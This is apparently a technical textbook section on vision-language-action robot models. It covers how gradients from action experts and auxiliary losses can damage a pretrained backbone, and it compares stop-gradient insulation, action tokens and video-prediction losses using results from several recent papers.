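A vision-language model learns to predict text from images and text, for example by answering questions about photographs. A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts from such a network, called the backbone, and learns to control a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text. Many later models instead add an action expert, a smaller network that takes the backbone's features and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. Researchers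 hope the robot can then follow instructions about objects that appeared only in the backbone's web data.

The control loss in these models trains them to imitate people operating the robot remotely, by penalising differences between the model's commands and theirs. Unlike reinforcement learning, this provides a target at every step, so scarce reward is not a problem, and the data stay the same however the policy changes. The pretraining loss also differs from the prediction losses in earlier sections, because it mostly concerns text rather than the results of the agent's actions. These experiments can therefore show how a new loss disturbs existing features, but not how prediction and reward interact when an agent learns by trial and error.

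### How a new module can harm the backbone

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in π0, a VLA model whose action expert starts from random parameters. π0 learned slowly and often ignored instructions. In one test, the researchers told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. The paper attributes these problems to the gradients that the untrained expert sends into the backbone.

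A small example shows how the control loss could damage a pretrained feature. Suppose the backbone computes a feature b = 1, which its text output depends on, and the action expert multiplies b by w. The correct action is 1, so the expert only has to learn w = 1. If w starts at −0.5, the squared error is (wb − 1)² = 2.25, and its slope with respect to b is 2(wb − 1)w = 1.5. Training therefore lowers b at first, although b was already right. With very small training steps, b falls to 0.87, then rises and settles at 1.20, with w at 0.83. The action is now correct, but the feature has changed by 20%, which may spoil the text output. With a stop-gradient on b, the feature stays at 1 and w rises to 1.

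Knowledge insulation applies this stop-gradient in the attention layers, the only place where the expert and the backbone interact. Each token in an attention layer has a query, a key and a value. An action token i compares its query with the keys of other tokens to get a set of weights p_ij, then takes the weighted average of their values:

output_i = Σ_{j in backbone} p_ij sg(v_j) + Σ_{j in expert} p_ij v_j

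The attention weights p_ij are computed from q_i · sg(k_j) for backbone tokens and from q_i · k_j for the expert's own tokens. The backbone's keys and values both need a stop-gradient, because either could carry the expert's gradient into the backbone. The expert still receives all the backbone's information in the forward pass. The stop-gradient protects the backbone's pretrained features, much as Yarats and colleagues blocked the actor's gradient because it harmed a shared encoder. Self-predictive agents instead use stop-gradients to prevent representation collapse.

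### Why the backbone learns action tokens

If the stop-gradient were the only change, the backbone would learn nothing from the demonstrated actions, and its pretrained features are not enough for robot control. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the new parameters, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts.

The backbone is also trained to predict the demonstrated actions as discrete tokens, so it learns which details matter for movement without receiving gradients through the untrained action expert. A method called FAST compresses each sequence of motor commands into a short series of tokens, which the backbone can predict the same way it predicts words. A mask keeps the action expert from reading these tokens, since it could otherwise copy the actions from them.

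The robot does not use the tokens when it acts, because writing them is slow. An earlier model, π0-FAST, needed about 750 milliseconds to write the tokens for one second of movement. The expert produces its commands much faster by flow matching, in which it starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of commands. In simplified form, the combined loss is

L = −Σ ln p(token) + α ‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖²

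The first term covers action tokens and ordinary text. In the second term, a is the demonstrated sequence of commands, ω is random noise, and a_τ is a mixture of the two. The expert learns to predict ω − a, and f is its output.

Without the stop-gradient, α determines how strongly the expert's flow-matching loss changes the backbone relative to the token loss. Driess and colleagues set α to 1 because, with the stop-gradient, the flow-matching loss updates only the expert and the token loss updates only the backbone, so the two losses share no parameters. Learning text and learning action tokens can still conflict, because both update the same backbone parameters. The token loss on actions is also a control loss, so the backbone still receives a control signal through the action tokens.

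### Training speed, language and generalisation

In one test of training speed, the robot had to sort 12 objects from a table into two containers. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Computing both action losses takes about 20% more compute per step, so the saving is still large. But π0-FAST, which has no separate expert, trained about as quickly as the insulated model, so the faster training may come mostly from the action tokens.

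The stop-gradient seems to matter more for following instructions. When the task was to open a kitchen drawer and put the right objects inside, both π0 and a model trained on the two action losses without a stop-gradient had trouble following instructions, while the insulated model did better. On the table task, however, the model without a stop-gradient also followed instructions well if its training included general image and text data, such as captions and questions about pictures. Continued training on the original task can apparently protect some of the same abilities as blocking the gradient.

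The results on generalisation are mixed. On tabletop tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the insulated model scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST. Each score has an uncertainty of ±0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the insulated model succeeded 96.0% of the time on a group of 90 tasks, 1 point above the best earlier result listed. On 10 longer tasks it succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. The general image and text data were particularly important when the robot had to move objects that were not in its robot training data.

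### An added prediction head

A gradient from an auxiliary prediction loss can also damage a VLA model. *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) added an affordance head, which predicts where the robot's gripper will next touch an object. The paper obtained the correct locations by replaying demonstrations in the simulator, and trained the head to mark each one as a bright spot on the camera image.

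Their base model had a 2-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert. Unlike in knowledge insulation, the expert's gradient reached the backbone throughout training, with or without the new head. The stop-gradient applied only to the affordance loss. They tested each version on four groups of 10 LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task:

| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
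| No affordance head | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Head, gradient allowed into backbone | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Head, gradient blocked | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

When the gradient was allowed, average success was 7.6 points lower than for the model without the head. Nearly all of the drop came from the Goal tasks, which depend most on understanding the instruction. Success also fell somewhat on Spatial tasks, but it reached 100% on Object tasks and rose slightly on the long tasks. The robot could still reach and move objects, but it was much worse at using the instruction to choose what to do.

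An and colleagues ran each version with only one random seed, and the 85.5% figure comes from a preliminary configuration, so part of the 7.6-point gap may have other causes. In other preliminary experiments, success on Goal tasks fell from 94% to below 32%, which makes it less likely that the damage was due to chance.

Blocking the gradient alone did not produce the full gain. The affordance head passes an internal feature to the action expert through a learned connection. When this connection started at zero, it stayed weak, and average success was 93.6%. Starting it with random values raised average success to 96.2%, apparently because the expert then learned to use the feature. Changing the loss weight on the affordance head made little difference in this design.

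Supplying the correct contact locations as an extra input image did not work either. In a separate preliminary test, it lowered success from 94.0% to 88.3%, and success on the long tasks fell by 19 points. The researchers think the policy learned to rely on the marked location as a shortcut and used the instruction less.

### When blocking the gradient costs more than it saves

Driess and colleagues always combined insulation with action tokens, so their experiments do not show how well insulation works without the tokens. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, November 2026) varied the two separately. Its main experiments used a driving model whose action expert predicts acceleration and steering. All versions of the model also trained on questions about images and on written explanations of driving decisions.

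They first compared predicted paths with recorded ones. With action tokens, letting the expert's gradient reach the backbone made little difference. Without them, it reduced the average error by about 26% in ordinary scenes and 24% in unusual ones. The tokens and the expert's gradient both train the backbone on the actions it should support, so either can partly replace the other. Without tokens, blocking the gradient removes the only loss that directly trains the backbone on future actions.

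The results changed when the model had to drive in a simulator, where its own mistakes affect what it sees next. The table shows the average share of the driving route completed and the average progress on three simulated robot-arm tasks. For the arm tasks, the researchers retrained two existing VLA models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

| Test | Tokens, blocked | Tokens, allowed | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, allowed |
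|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained from the start | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Driving, backbone trained first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, expert trained first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Robot arm, π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Letting the gradient reach the backbone helped in every comparison without action tokens and in four of the five with them. In the fifth, which used a driving model whose backbone was first trained on action tokens, blocking the gradient made almost no difference. On the robot-arm tasks, both models did best without tokens and with the gradient allowed, so adding a second action loss does not always help.

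Insulation did not clearly protect the driving model's language either. With tokens, an automatic judge accepted 64.7% of the model's explanations in ordinary scenes when the gradient was blocked and 64.9% when it was allowed. But every version kept training on language, which may have protected that ability even without insulation. Producing these explanations is also a much narrower ability than understanding varied instructions to a robot.

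Whether to block the gradient therefore depends on the rest of the training. The case for blocking is strongest when the backbone has another way to learn about actions and could lose abilities that the other training data do not protect. Blocking can do serious harm when the expert's gradient is the backbone's only source of information about actions. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test physical robots, so the smaller differences are uncertain. More route progress also does not always mean safer driving, since allowing the gradient led to more at-fault collisions in the versions that trained one part first and used tokens.

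By contrast, real-robot results in *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) weakly favor blocking the expert's gradient. The researchers trained a two-armed robot with action tokens and tested it on six tasks, with 25 attempts at each. Blocking the gradient raised average success from 17.3% to 26.0%. When the model also learned to predict the next step of a task in words, the increase was smaller, from 24.7% to 28.0%. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the first increase is suggestive, but the second could easily be due to chance.

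The loss weights may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Choghari and colleagues gave the expert's loss a weight of 10, while the driving study used 1. If the expert's gradient reaches the backbone, a weight of 10 makes any interference from it ten times as strong relative to the token loss. Training at several weights, with that gradient allowed into the backbone, would show whether a smaller weight removes the harm.

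### Predicting video and actions together

Some robot models use a video generator as their backbone and train it to predict future images as well as actions. They therefore have a prediction loss of the kind discussed in earlier sections, unlike VLA models that predict only text and actions. WAM-RL used such a model with reinforcement learning, but the models below learn actions by imitation.

In *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers isolated the effect of the video loss. They combined a 5-billion-parameter video generator with a 1-billion-parameter action expert and trained both on

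L = L_action + λ L_video

The action expert can read features of the current image but not the future frames, and the model does not generate any video when it controls the robot. The video loss can therefore improve the actions only by changing the shared features. Removing it while keeping the same architecture gave these results:

| Test | With video loss | Without video loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.6% | 93.5% |
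| RoboTwin, over 50 simulated two-arm tasks | 91.8% | 83.8% |

When folding towels on a real robot, the version trained without the video loss succeeded only 10% of the time, much less often than the versions trained with it. Two other versions, which generated future video before or while choosing actions, scored between 90.6% and 98.5% on the simulated tests, close to the version that generated none. Yuan and colleagues conclude that predicting video is useful mainly because of what the model learns in training. Other kinds of training can also produce good features, since the best model at folding towels was π0.5, a VLA model pretrained on a large amount of robot data.

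The video loss may help by teaching the backbone about the robot's surroundings, or by preserving features that the action loss would otherwise damage. *X-World* (2026) provides evidence that the order of training matters. Its model can first adapt a video generator to robot videos, then pretrain on actions from many robots, and finally train on the target tasks. The table shows average LIBERO success with and without each of the first two stages:

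| | No action pretraining | Action pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| No video adaptation | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Video adaptation | 97.4% | 98.5% |

Action pretraining helped slightly after video adaptation but hurt without it. The drop without video adaptation was larger on the long tasks, from 81.2% to 72.4%. This fits the idea that a control loss can damage features that are not yet suited to the robot.

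After video adaptation in *X-World*, removing the video loss from the final stage lowered average success only from 98.5% to 98.3%. Fast-WAM had no separate stage of robot video training, so its joint video loss may have served the same purpose as *X-World*'s video adaptation stage. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) reports that success fell sharply when joint training started directly from a general video generator. Training on robot video alone for 4,000 to 5,000 steps before adding the action loss fixed this. Fast-WAM did well without this preparation, so it is not always necessary.

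LIBERO may also be too easy to show the full benefit of a prediction loss. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), removing the loss for predicting future representations lowered success on LIBERO only from 97.4% to 96.3%. Success fell more on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes and instructions to test robustness, from 72.7% to 67.6%.

The gradients of the prediction and action losses can point in opposing directions. *ATI-VLA* (2026) compares them on the shared parameters of two models that train on both losses, and their average cosine similarity was negative in each model. A method called PCGrad raised the average from −0.29 to −0.09 and improved performance on simulated and real tasks.

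When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the part that directly opposes the other. In the two-parameter example from the first section, the gradients were (3, 1) for prediction and (−1, 1) for control, with a cosine similarity of −0.45. PCGrad changes them to (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), so the combined gradient is (1.6, 3.2). A small step with learning rate η then lowers the control loss by 1.6η and the prediction loss by 8η, whereas adding the original gradients left the control loss unchanged.

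*ATI-VLA* did better still by applying the losses in separate stages. It first learns features that help predict the future and are also useful for action, then trains the policy on the action loss alone. This avoids conflicting gradients in the second stage, but the policy could still lose some of the features learned in the first.
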